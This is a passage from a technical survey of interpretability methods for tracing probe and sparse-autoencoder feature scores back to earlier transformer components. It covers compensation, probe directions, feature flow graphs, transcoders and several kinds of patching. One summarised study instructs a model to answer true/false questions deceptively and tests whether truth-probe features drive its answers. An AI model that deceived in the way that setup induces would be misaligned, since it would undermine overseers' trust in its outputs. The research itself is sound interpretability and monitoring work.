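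Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components always respond in proportion to the early signal, and that removing the signal only makes this response visible, even though it looks like a backup system that switches on when something breaks. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge factual statements as true or false. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

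Every statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. This allowed them to set the core's signal to any strength $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the two statements, and −1 is the partner's value. At each strength, they measured how much a later unit supported the correct answer. A unit that switches on only after damage would show no response until the signal fell below some threshold. The measurements instead fitted a straight line,

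$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that does not depend on the core and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

Of 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 16 had a positive slope and are relays, like attention 2 in the example, while 52 had a negative slope and are counterweights, like MLP 2. One neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model normally worked against the correct answer, with a contribution of −2.1, which rose to +3.9 as the experimenters weakened the core's signal and then reversed it. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose weights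 promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The relationship is also linear only within the natural range of the core's signal, and levels off beyond it.

If this account is right, a small total effect does not show that a component was unimportant in the ordinary run. The component may have written a large signal that counterweights partly cancelled, and removing the component removes both the signal and the cancellation. The counterweights appear as negative entries among the direct contributions, but those entries do not show what the counterweights respond to. Both studies of compensation measured the model's output, not a feature score in a middle layer, where fewer components could have responded.

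Later units respond in proportion to the signal, which also explains why different ways of removing it give different results. Replacing an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt leaves the signal at a different strength in each case. A reported total effect is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which replacement was used.

### Probe weights and the choice of inner product

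So far the direction $d$ has been fixed, but which components the split credits can depend on how researchers obtain $d$. For example, the probe weights that best separate two classes can differ from the vector difference between the classes. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about classifiers trained on brain recordings.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, gives an example with two measurements. The first is the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the second is only that noise. Adding them with equal weights recovers the quantity perfectly. The second measurement is unrelated to the quantity, and its weight only cancels the noise in the first.

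The remedy is to multiply the weight vector $w$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs, which gives the pattern $a = \Sigma w$, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes. According to *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, this pattern is equivalent to the difference between the classes. For a residual stream, that is the difference-of-means vector.

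The choice of direction can reverse the conclusion about which component supplied the signal. Suppose that component A writes a class difference of 2 along one axis, where activations within each class have a variance of 4, and component B writes a difference of 1 along another axis, where the variance is 0.25. The difference-of-means vector is proportional to (2, 1), so the dot product is 4 for A and 1 for B, and A supplies 80% of the total. Linear discriminant analysis, a common kind of probe, divides each difference by its variance to get (0.5, 4). The dot product is then 1 for A and 4 for B, so A supplies only 20%. A wrote more of the class difference, but the probe relies mostly on B's signal because it is less noisy.

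The two splits can also be seen as one direction measured with two inner products. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and the ordinary dot product is only one such rule. If $\delta$ is the difference of means and $\delta_c$ is the part that component $c$ wrote, the contributions are

$$\delta \cdot \delta_c \quad \text{and} \quad \delta^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} \delta_c$$

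where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within classes. Park and colleagues raised the question of the right inner product for language models, and proposed one under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product has no special claim when both vectors are things that the model writes. Apart from normalisation, one could stretch an axis of the stream in every block's output weights, shrink it in every block's input weights, and get the same text from the model with different dot products. Contributions add up to the whole under any inner product, so checking the sum does not help to choose one.

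How much this matters varies. For sentiment in GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the probe and difference-of-means directions were nearly identical. By contrast, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression truth probes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with different penalties on large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but the SAE features they weighted most changed with the penalty. The overlap between each probe's top 30 features and those of a probe trained without a penalty (shared features divided by all distinct features on the two lists) fell from 0.62 with a light penalty to 0.07 with a heavy one. A split along such a probe's weights would partly reflect the arbitrary choice of penalty.

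### When a probe's features do not drive the answer

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the features most aligned with a probe affect what the model does. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. As the probe, they used a published truth direction instead of logistic regression. This direction needs no penalty setting and separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They decomposed the stream at the last prompt token with an SAE of 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by the dot product between each feature's direction and the probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The gradient estimates how much a small change in the feature would shift that preference.

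The rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Twelve is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the answer was not especially sensitive to the other 88 probe-aligned features.

The next step was to remove sets of features from the stream and count how often the answer changed between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that appeared in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

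Several checks indicate that the answers changed for a specific reason and not because the model broke down. All outputs were still "True" or "False". Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe took away 13.9% of the stream's length, more than twice as much as removing 16 shared features (5.7%), but changed half as many answers. The probability distribution over next tokens also changed little. However, the SAE's reconstruction had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations, so some of the relevant signal may lie outside the features it found.

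The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the experimenters ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The rates were then 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. With 16 features removed, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the model more honest.

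The ranking by alignment uses only the probe's weights and the feature's direction. It ignores how active the feature is on the prompts. Under the SAE's decomposition, the probe's score is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. A feature's direct contribution is the whole product $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, while the ranking uses only the second factor. A perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing.

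To include the activations, Tiwari and colleagues learned a small set of features whose contributions best reproduced the probe's score. Removing 16 of these changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features, 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features and 5.4% for the 16 with the largest gradients. Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1%. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights, but weaker evidence against dot-product attribution, which uses each component's actual output. It covers only one model, layer and task. It also does not show which earlier components produced the features, because the features are parts of the residual stream at the layer where the direction was found.

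### Earlier forms of a concept

A model may also represent a concept along one direction in its early layers and along another in later layers. Suppose MLP 1 writes the concept along a direction $u$, and a later block reads $u$ and writes the concept along a perpendicular direction $v$. If researchers find the feature at a late layer, $d$ will be close to $v$. MLP 1's direct contribution will then be near zero, and the later block will seem to have created the whole feature.

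In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much concept directions change across layers in 29 base models, for 17 concepts including sentiment, deception and urgency. Henry computed each direction separately at every layer, as a difference of means over about 250 pairs of texts, and compared the directions at the first and last layers of a "concept allocation zone". Henry's companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), defines this zone as the layers around a peak in the separation between the two classes of text, bounded by the low points on either side. A concept had an average of 2.2 such zones per model.

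Across the 493 combinations of model and concept, the cosine similarity between the directions at a zone's entry and exit averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. Estimation error alone is unlikely to explain this. When Henry split the text pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, the two estimates had a mean similarity of 0.970 in seven models. However, that check used the layer with the clearest separation, and estimates at a zone's entry are probably noisier. The two estimates were also much less similar in gemma-2-2b, at 0.760.

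The cosine similarity of 0.285 depends partly on how the method divides the layers, since longer zones leave more room for change. It could also be this low with the early signal fully intact. If later blocks leave the entry difference in place and add a perpendicular difference 3.4 times as long, the cosine similarity is about 0.285. Splitting the score along the exit direction would then give the entry signal a share of only 8%, the square of the cosine, although all of it is still in the stream.

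There is some evidence that the later forms depend on the earlier ones. In three models, Henry ablated the directions of a concept's earlier zones and measured how well the classes separated at the model's final layer, where the concept's last zone always ends. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, and the average drop ranged from 15% to 40% across the models. A dot product with the final direction would not have shown all of this dependence.

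If directions keep changing inside a zone, it seems sensible to use the one at its end. Henry applies that direction at the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer, or at the model's final layer if the zone ends there. To test this, he ablated the concept's direction at the handoff layers in one run and at the layers of peak separation in another, then compared how well the classes separated at the end of the model. Ablating at the handoff layers reduced separation more in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But the handoff layers are always at or after the peak layer, and ablating later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

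The first control for depth compared the handoff layers with one other layer at a similar depth, and the handoff layers won 361 of 382 cases. This comparison was unfair because it ablated every handoff layer, about 2.6 on average, but only one control layer. With one control layer of similar depth for each handoff layer, the handoff layers won only 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. Henry withdrew the earlier claim in the paper's second version. The matched control is imperfect, since 453 cases needed at least one control layer from inside a zone, but it leaves no good evidence that the handoff layer is better than other layers at its depth. The experiment measured separation between classes, not what the models wrote.

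### Passing credit through later components

Relays and changing directions both make the split credit the last component that wrote the signal instead of the components that supplied it. One response is to trace each component's output through the layers in between before taking the dot product. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a single additional pass through the model.

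The method divides the stream into parts, for example one per input token or attention head, and sends each part through the remaining layers separately. Attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations keep their values from the ordinary run. With frozen attention weights, a head acts linearly, so what it copies from each part is well defined. If an early MLP wrote the concept along $u$ and a head turned it into $v$, the early MLP's part now contains that $v$, and that part's dot product with $d$ is no longer zero.

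MLP neurons need an additional rule, because a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of all parts together. Hong and colleagues divide neuron $k$'s output among the parts in the proportions

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(g_k \cdot x_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(g_k \cdot x_{m'})}$$

where $x_m$ is part $m$ of the stream and $g_k$ is the neuron's vector of input weights. The proportions sum to 1, so all parts together still add up to the original stream.

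One of Hong and colleagues' tests is closely related to where a feature's signal comes from. They gave models questions together with false information and used a truthfulness probe to choose which tokens to mask. The existing method, TACS, scores each token by the activation at that token, while DePass traces the probe's score back to the input tokens that produced it. On factual questions from the CounterFact dataset, the false information reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 58% to 10%. Masking with TACS raised it to 26%, and masking the same number of tokens with DePass raised it to 43%. DePass did better than TACS on this dataset in all six models tested. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did better in four models and worse in two, both from the Qwen2 family.

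These results support the method's ranking, since masking a token and rerunning the model measures a total effect. They do not show that the amounts are right. The parts would sum to the original stream under any rule whose proportions sum to 1, so their doing so is not evidence for this one. The rule also has odd consequences. If one part supplies an input of 2 to a neuron and another supplies 0, they receive 88% and 12% of its output. Dividing the second part into 99 smaller ones that each supply 0 reduces the first part's share to 7%, although nothing in the model has changed. Even a part that lowers the neuron's input receives a positive share of the output. The order of the parts is therefore more trustworthy than their sizes, at least for a single neuron.

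Freezing also leaves out some of the ways one component influences another. These second-order effects occur when someone changes the model's activations, although Hong and colleagues present their removal as an advantage because it makes the decomposition exact. A component that makes a head attend to a particular token gets no credit for doing so, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed. Similarly, a component whose output determines whether a neuron is active gets credit for a share of the neuron's output, but not for the full difference that removing the component would make. The method also leaves out changes in the normalisation scale.

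In the three-layer example, attention 2's contribution fell by 1.2 when MLP 1 lost its contrast. Perhaps 0.7 of this was signal that the head had copied from MLP 1, and the other 0.5 disappeared because the head now attended to less relevant tokens. A frozen pass would show only the 0.7 as MLP 1's effect. To find the remaining 0.5, an experimenter has to change MLP 1's output and let attention 2 recompute its attention weights.

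## Tracing a probe or dictionary feature back through earlier layers

Researchers usually train a separate SAE on the residual stream of each layer. Each SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole stream at its layer, including what earlier blocks wrote. If a signal for particle physics enters the stream at layer 7 and stays there, every later dictionary needs an entry for it. These entries have unrelated index numbers and slightly different directions, so they look like separate features even if the model computed the signal only once. So finding a feature in layer 20's dictionary is no evidence that layer 20 produced it.

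Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features across layers by comparing the SAEs' weights, without running any text through the model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, extended the matching to attention and MLP outputs. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, they started with a layer-24 feature for particle physics and looked for its counterpart in every other layer. They found 19 residual-stream features from layer 7 to layer 25, and 17 of these have labels that mention particle physics in Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

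### Matching features by cosine similarity

The method starts from a feature in the residual stream after some layer. Its decoder vector $f$, the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active, serves as the feature direction. Laptev and colleagues compare $f$ with every decoder vector in three other dictionaries, trained on the stream entering the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. For each dictionary $P$ they keep the best match,

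$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot w_k^{(P)}$$

where $w_k^{(P)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$. All the vectors have unit length, so the score is a cosine similarity. The three scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Match in the incoming stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The stream carried the feature forward |
| High | High | A block changed or reinforced an existing feature |
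| Low | High | A block of this layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | The matching does not explain the feature |

Repeating the search one layer at a time gives a flow graph. In the particle-physics graph, the layer-7 feature had a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, and 0.30 with a layer-6 feature for dark matter. For the next several layers, the similarity was high with the residual stream and low with the MLP. At layer 17, it was 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 with the incoming residual stream. On this reading, two MLP blocks supplied most of the feature's signal, and the residual stream carried it through the layers between them.

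Laptev and colleagues classify the features at layers 7 and 17 as existing features that an MLP changed. But in one of their steering experiments, they cut the graphs wherever the residual match fell below 0.5, and both features would count as new under that threshold. Whether a layer counts as a feature's origin therefore depends partly on the threshold.

The search also returns the nearest match even when it is a poor one. The particle-physics graph starts at layer 0 with a feature labelled as being about neglect or care in family relationships, which is unlikely to be an early form of particle physics. Small changes can add up over many layers. If each step turned the direction randomly, leaving a cosine of 0.9 with the previous one, the cosine with the starting direction would be about 0.35 after ten steps. A flow graph can therefore follow a concept whose direction changes with depth,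 but it can also drift to a different concept.

### Testing the matches on text and by intervention

To see whether matched features activate together, Laptev and colleagues sampled 250 texts from each of four datasets (web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each text. For every active residual feature, they recorded which of its three matches were also active. Similarity predicted joint activation reasonably well. Features whose only active match was in the MLP output became more common around layer 18 and rarer afterwards, while features that the residual stream had carried forward became more common in the last ten layers, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features.

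However, the largest group of features had no active match at all. Very few had a match in the attention output, but this may be due to the dictionaries rather than the model. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs for Gemma because the public ones decompose the heads' outputs before those outputs enter the residual stream. When they repeated the analysis with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, attention matches were much more common, and they suspect their own attention SAEs were not good enough.

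A feature's history also varied with the text. A feature that had only an attention match at one token had a 45% chance of appearing elsewhere with both an attention match and a residual one. It is therefore safer to trace a feature's signal at a particular token than to assign the feature a single origin.

The intervention test covered 13,106 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18, drawn from 35 web texts. Laptev and colleagues subtracted the matched feature's contribution at the chosen token,

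$$h \leftarrow h - a\,w$$

where $a$ is its activation and $w$ its decoder vector, and let the rest of the layer recompute. They then checked whether the target feature switched off and how far its activation fell. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so the ranking by similarity carries causal information.

Matches in the incoming stream had the most influence, partly because whatever an experimenter subtracts from the stream before a layer is also missing after it, unless a block compensates. The test therefore confirms that the stream carried the signal forward, but does not show which block first wrote it.

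Removing one match lowered a feature's activation less when the feature had other active matches, and switching the feature off usually required removing all of them. Even then, many features stayed active about as often as they switched off. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the matching misses some causes, which could include other features or signals from other tokens.

These tests cover one layer at a time, so they do not show that the layer-7 feature in the particle-physics graph causes the one at layer 24. A further experiment weakened related features across many layers while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. This scored better than weakening only the ten initial features, on a single score that rewarded both avoiding scientific topics and staying coherent. But the score rated only the finished text, and the experiment changed many features together, so the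 result is weak evidence for any particular link between features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The matching compares the directions that two features write. But a later feature activates based on the direction its encoder reads, which may differ from the direction it writes. Measuring an earlier feature's effect on a later one across an MLP block is difficult because the block is nonlinear and the effect changes with the prompt.

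Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP block with a transcoder, which approximates the block's output as a sum of a few features. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines its activation from the block's input, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output. If feature $i$ in an earlier layer has activation $z_i$, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same token is

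$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, since $d_i \cdot e_j$ is computed from the weights and measures how strongly the two features are connected in general. A signal can also arrive from another token through an attention head. In that case, the same split used for a feature score gives the contribution of each head and source token, with $e_j$ in place of the feature direction.

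Repeating these calculations produces an attribution graph. The experimenter finds the features that contribute most to the target, then the features that contribute most to those, and discards the weaker connections. The search can end at the embedding, when the token itself supplies the signal. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute directly to one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, without needing any example texts. The highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", so the feature apparently responds to the endings of mostly Polish surnames.

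Transcoders for single layers can still contain a new copy of the same feature at every layer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by allowing a feature to read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{m}_{l'} = \sum_{l \le l'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l \to l'} z_l + b_{l'}$$

Here $\hat{m}_{l'}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l'$, $z_l$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $l$, and $b_{l'}$ is a constant. One feature can then replace many repeated ones. But a feature's layer is where the transcoder reads it, which may not be where the model writes the signal. A layer-0 feature can account for something the real model's layer-20 MLP writes, if layer-0 activations predict it.

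### Making a probe score the target

Attribution graphs usually explain why a model favours a particular next token, which leaves out concepts that the model represents but does not express. For example, if a harassment report quotes a toxic message, the model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and a graph for that word may not include the features that detected the toxicity. Concept-Targeted Attribution, by Palit and colleagues, keeps the graph but replaces the next-token logit with a probe's score. The probes are difference-of-means directions at the last token of a text, each from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. The graphs use open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

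Palit and colleagues take the score for the graph at the layer where the mean score on positive examples rises most steeply, which they call the belief point. They prefer it to the layer of highest probe accuracy because the residual stream retains what earlier layers wrote, so a probe can be very accurate many layers after the model formed the concept. A steep rise suggests that the model is still adding to the signal. They also require the accuracy at the belief point to be within 2% to 8% of its peak. In Gemma-2-2B, the belief points were layer 22 for toxicity, layer 21 for sentiment, layer 15 for reasoning and layer 14 for truthfulness.

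The steepest rise is a better guide than accuracy to where a signal grows, but it does not locate the signal's source. For the toxicity probe, two features that read at layer 0, one for slurs about mental capacity and one for expletives and other slurs, each appeared in about half of the prompts. In a regression that predicted the probe's score from the features present, either one shifted the prediction by more than 17 points. Predictions from such features had a rank correlation with the actual scores of at least 0.66 at every layer, and 0.86 at layer 10. Much of what the probe measures at layer 22 therefore seems to depend on words that were already detectable at layer 0.

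Belief points may also shift towards late layers because the stream grows with depth. If all parts of the stream grew by the same proportion at each layer, the score's largest absolute rise would come at the end, even though no layer had made the concept more prominent. Dividing the score by the stream's norm at each layer would be a simple way to check this.

A feature's label also may not describe what the feature represents in every context. The layer-0 feature for expletives and slurs also appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, with nearly the same activation on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues interpret it there as a marker of film-review style. A feature can thus contribute to a probe's raw score without helping to separate the two classes, as a component can in dot-product attribution.

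### What happens when the graph's features are removed

To test the graphs, Palit and colleagues built two for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the most likely next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both, using 50 prompts per concept. The table lists the resulting probe scores for toxicity and truthfulness and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

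| Model, concept and layer | Nothing removed | Probe-only features | Token-only features | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity, 22 | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness, 14 | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity, 14 | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

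For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the roughly 190 probe-only features reduced the probe's score by 60% without changing any predicted tokens. Removing the roughly 347 token-only features changed every predicted token but left the score almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the probe graph contains features that the score depends on. It also shows that features can strongly affect a probe's score while having very little effect on the model's next word.

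Palit and colleagues go further and describe detecting a concept and generating text as separate circuits. The shared features are evidence against a clean separation. There were only about 166 for toxicity, yet removing them lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only features did, and it also changed 38% of the tokens. The selection method also favours a clear split, because a feature is classed as probe-only when its estimated effect on the next token is small. The ablation confirms that those estimates were good, but it does not show that the two processes have little in common. A change in one predicted token is also a narrow measure of behaviour.

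In Gemma-2-2B, the features that supply the truthfulness score overlap more with those that help determine the next token. Removing the probe-only features cut the score by 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, whereas removing the shared features cut it by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens.

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness changed the score by only about 0.001. The graph had only about 11 of these features, and the probe at layer 1 was right only 55.2% of the time, so there was hardly any signal to trace. The sentiment result in the same model is harder to explain. The score began at −0.47, because the test prompts were negative, and rose to 2.40 when the experimenters removed the probe-only features. Palit and colleagues describe this as the expected reduction in magnitude, but the score crossed zero and ended about five times as far from zero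 as it began. The removed features evidently affected the score, but they were not simply its source.

Each ablation removed features from many layers at once, which is the main limitation for tracing the signal's origin. The result supports the set of features as a whole but does not show how much of the effect comes from early or late layers. Removing the probe-only features one layer at a time would show this.

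### Edges drawn from geometric similarity

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors from connections between SAE features. It connects features in two successive dictionaries if both are clearly active on the same prompt and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then keeps the 30 connections that best distinguish prompts with the target behaviour from contrasting prompts. Each layer's steering vector is the average decoder direction of that layer's features in the remaining connections, and the method adds these vectors at several layers at once.

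The similarity requirement is weak, since a cosine of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.08. The dictionaries for this model were at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so an edge leaves out everything that happens in the layers between them. Two features could also meet both conditions because each responds separately to the same word.

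CircuitSteer's steering results are fairly good. Saadatinia and colleagues tested it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks, two on toxicity, one on anger and one on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). They required a minimum reduction in the behaviour and set limits on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model. CircuitSteer met these conditions in all eight combinations of model and task, and none of the eight competing methods did. It had the largest reduction in only three combinations, so its advantage is more in consistency than in the size of the reduction. The lower limit on perplexity was loose, at 1% of the normal value, and may have let some repetitive text through.

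These results support the steering vectors but not the edges, because the edges only determine which features are averaged. On one of the toxicity tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the full method reduced toxicity by 0.075. The reduction was 0.088 without the similarity requirement, and still 0.062 with a random projection in place of the trained SAE. The similarity requirement seems to matter more for sycophancy in the same model, where only the full method steered without spoiling the text.

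When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the contrasting non-toxic prompts with Wikipedia text, only 36% of the edges in the old and new sets combined appeared in both. Steering still reduced toxicity by 0.170, compared with 0.167 with the original prompts. If quite different edges lead to nearly the same steering effect, the effect cannot show which edges are real. Saadatinia and colleagues describe their two conditions as approximating causal influence without establishing it. Testing an edge between layers 6 and 12 would mean removing the layer-6 feature and measuring whether the layer-12 feature weakens, as Laptev and colleagues did within single layers.

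## Testing the origin by changing earlier components

Activation patching is the usual way to measure an earlier component's total effect on a feature score. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run.

### The order of the test

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, with the same number of tokens so that positions line up.
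2. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every attention and MLP block.
3. Run the concept prompt again, replace one earlier component's output with its output on the neutral prompt, and let all later components recompute.
4. Measure the feature score at the finding layer, then let the run continue and measure the behaviour.
5. Repeat for other components and other pairs.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) illustrates the first step with sentences about Matthew and Robert that differ only in which man gives the ring. The model should name the other man as the recipient. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned, and the replacement prompts change the last two digits of that year to 01. A component that favours years after the given one will then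 favour any year after 01, so patching it produces a recognisable error.

The replacement can also go the other way, from the concept prompt into a run on the neutral prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) accept both as measures of a component's contribution, but the results differ when components overlap. Suppose two heads each write enough signal for a later MLP to recognise the concept. Replacing either head's output on the concept prompt changes little, because the other head is enough, but copying either head's output into the neutral run produces the whole signal. If the MLP needs both heads, the results are reversed.

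Step 4 needs two measurements because a patch can lower the score without changing the behaviour, as in the toxicity experiment by Palit and colleagues. The behaviour can also persist because later layers compensate, although McGrath and colleagues found that at every layer past the 13th, compensation made up for only part of the direct effect removed by the ablation.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single heads or neurons later. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives an example of the first stage. The experimenters swapped the names in a prompt, which disrupted the model's preference for the correct description. They then copied the residual stream at the name tokens from the original run into the swapped run, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 12 restored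 93% of the preference, copying it after layer 16 restored 56%, and copying it after layer 24 restored none.

Copying the stream at certain marker tokens showed the opposite pattern, restoring less than 5% before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16. The information therefore moved from the names to the markers in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the markers earlier failed because information from the swapped names reached them again afterwards.

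### Path patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect along all routes at once. Path patching isolates one route by changing only what a chosen receiver gets from a chosen sender. As *Observable Propagation* (2023) explains, the input to any block is a sum of earlier outputs, so the experimenter can isolate a single connection by replacing one term of that sum and leaving the rest unchanged.

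*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure as two runs, both on the original prompt. In the first, the experimenter replaces the sender's output, freezes the other attention heads at their ordinary values, and records what the receiver then computes. In the second, only the receiver is set to its recorded value, and everything after it recomputes. MLP blocks are not frozen in the first run, so a route the paper counts as direct from one head to another may pass through an MLP. Testing whether an MLP transformed the signal on the way requires freezing the MLPs too.

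If the receiver is the stream at the finding layer and all other blocks are frozen, path patching gives the direct effect, which the dot product already provides. Path patching is more useful when the receiver is a component between the sender and that layer. In the invented three-layer model, attention 2 accounted for 1.2 of MLP 1's total effect. Patching only the input to attention 2's OV circuit would measure how much of this was copied signal (0.7 in the example), and patching only the input to its QK circuit would measure how much came from a change in attention. The two results may not sum to exactly 1.2, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the values it copies.

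*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the components on it. There are too many routes to test them all. A 12-layer model has 24 blocks, and a signal can pass through or bypass each one, which makes about 17 million routes at a single token position, without counting heads separately. Path patching is therefore a way to check a few connections after ordinary patching has narrowed the search.

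### Attribution patching and when it fails

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron outputs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to every component's output. If $o_c$ is component $c$'s output on the concept prompt and $o_c'$ its output on the neutral one, the estimated fall in the score is

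$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_c = (o_c - o_c') \cdot \nabla_{o_c} s_L, \qquad \nabla_{o_c} s_L = d + \sum_{j \text{ after } c} J_j^\top d$$

where $J_j$ describes how the output of a later component $j$ responds to a tiny change in $o_c$. The term $d$ gives the direct effect, and the sum adds a straight-line estimate of the later components' response. For the last block before the score is taken, nothing later can respond and the estimate is exact.

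Most studies use a score based on the model's output, but the method works just as well with a feature score. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* to find the attention heads that contribute to SAE features for spatial relations in models that take images and text. They compared an ordinary run with an altered run in which the image tokens' embeddings were replaced with an average over many examples. A few heads had notably high scores, and these were mostly the same heads whether the gradients came from the ordinary run or the altered one. Both versions rely on the same linear approximation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than patching those heads would be.

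The estimate fails when the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the whole change. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Moving $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers $F$ by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is zero.

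Attention has the same problem. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query has almost no effect, but replacing the query entirely can shift its attention to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that this made attribution patching miss many important parts of QK circuits in Pythia-12B. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

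Kramár and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, the estimated total is zero. Counterweights like those described by Ahmad and colleagues would make such cancellation common. To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results.

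Integrated gradients handle flat regions by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two outputs:

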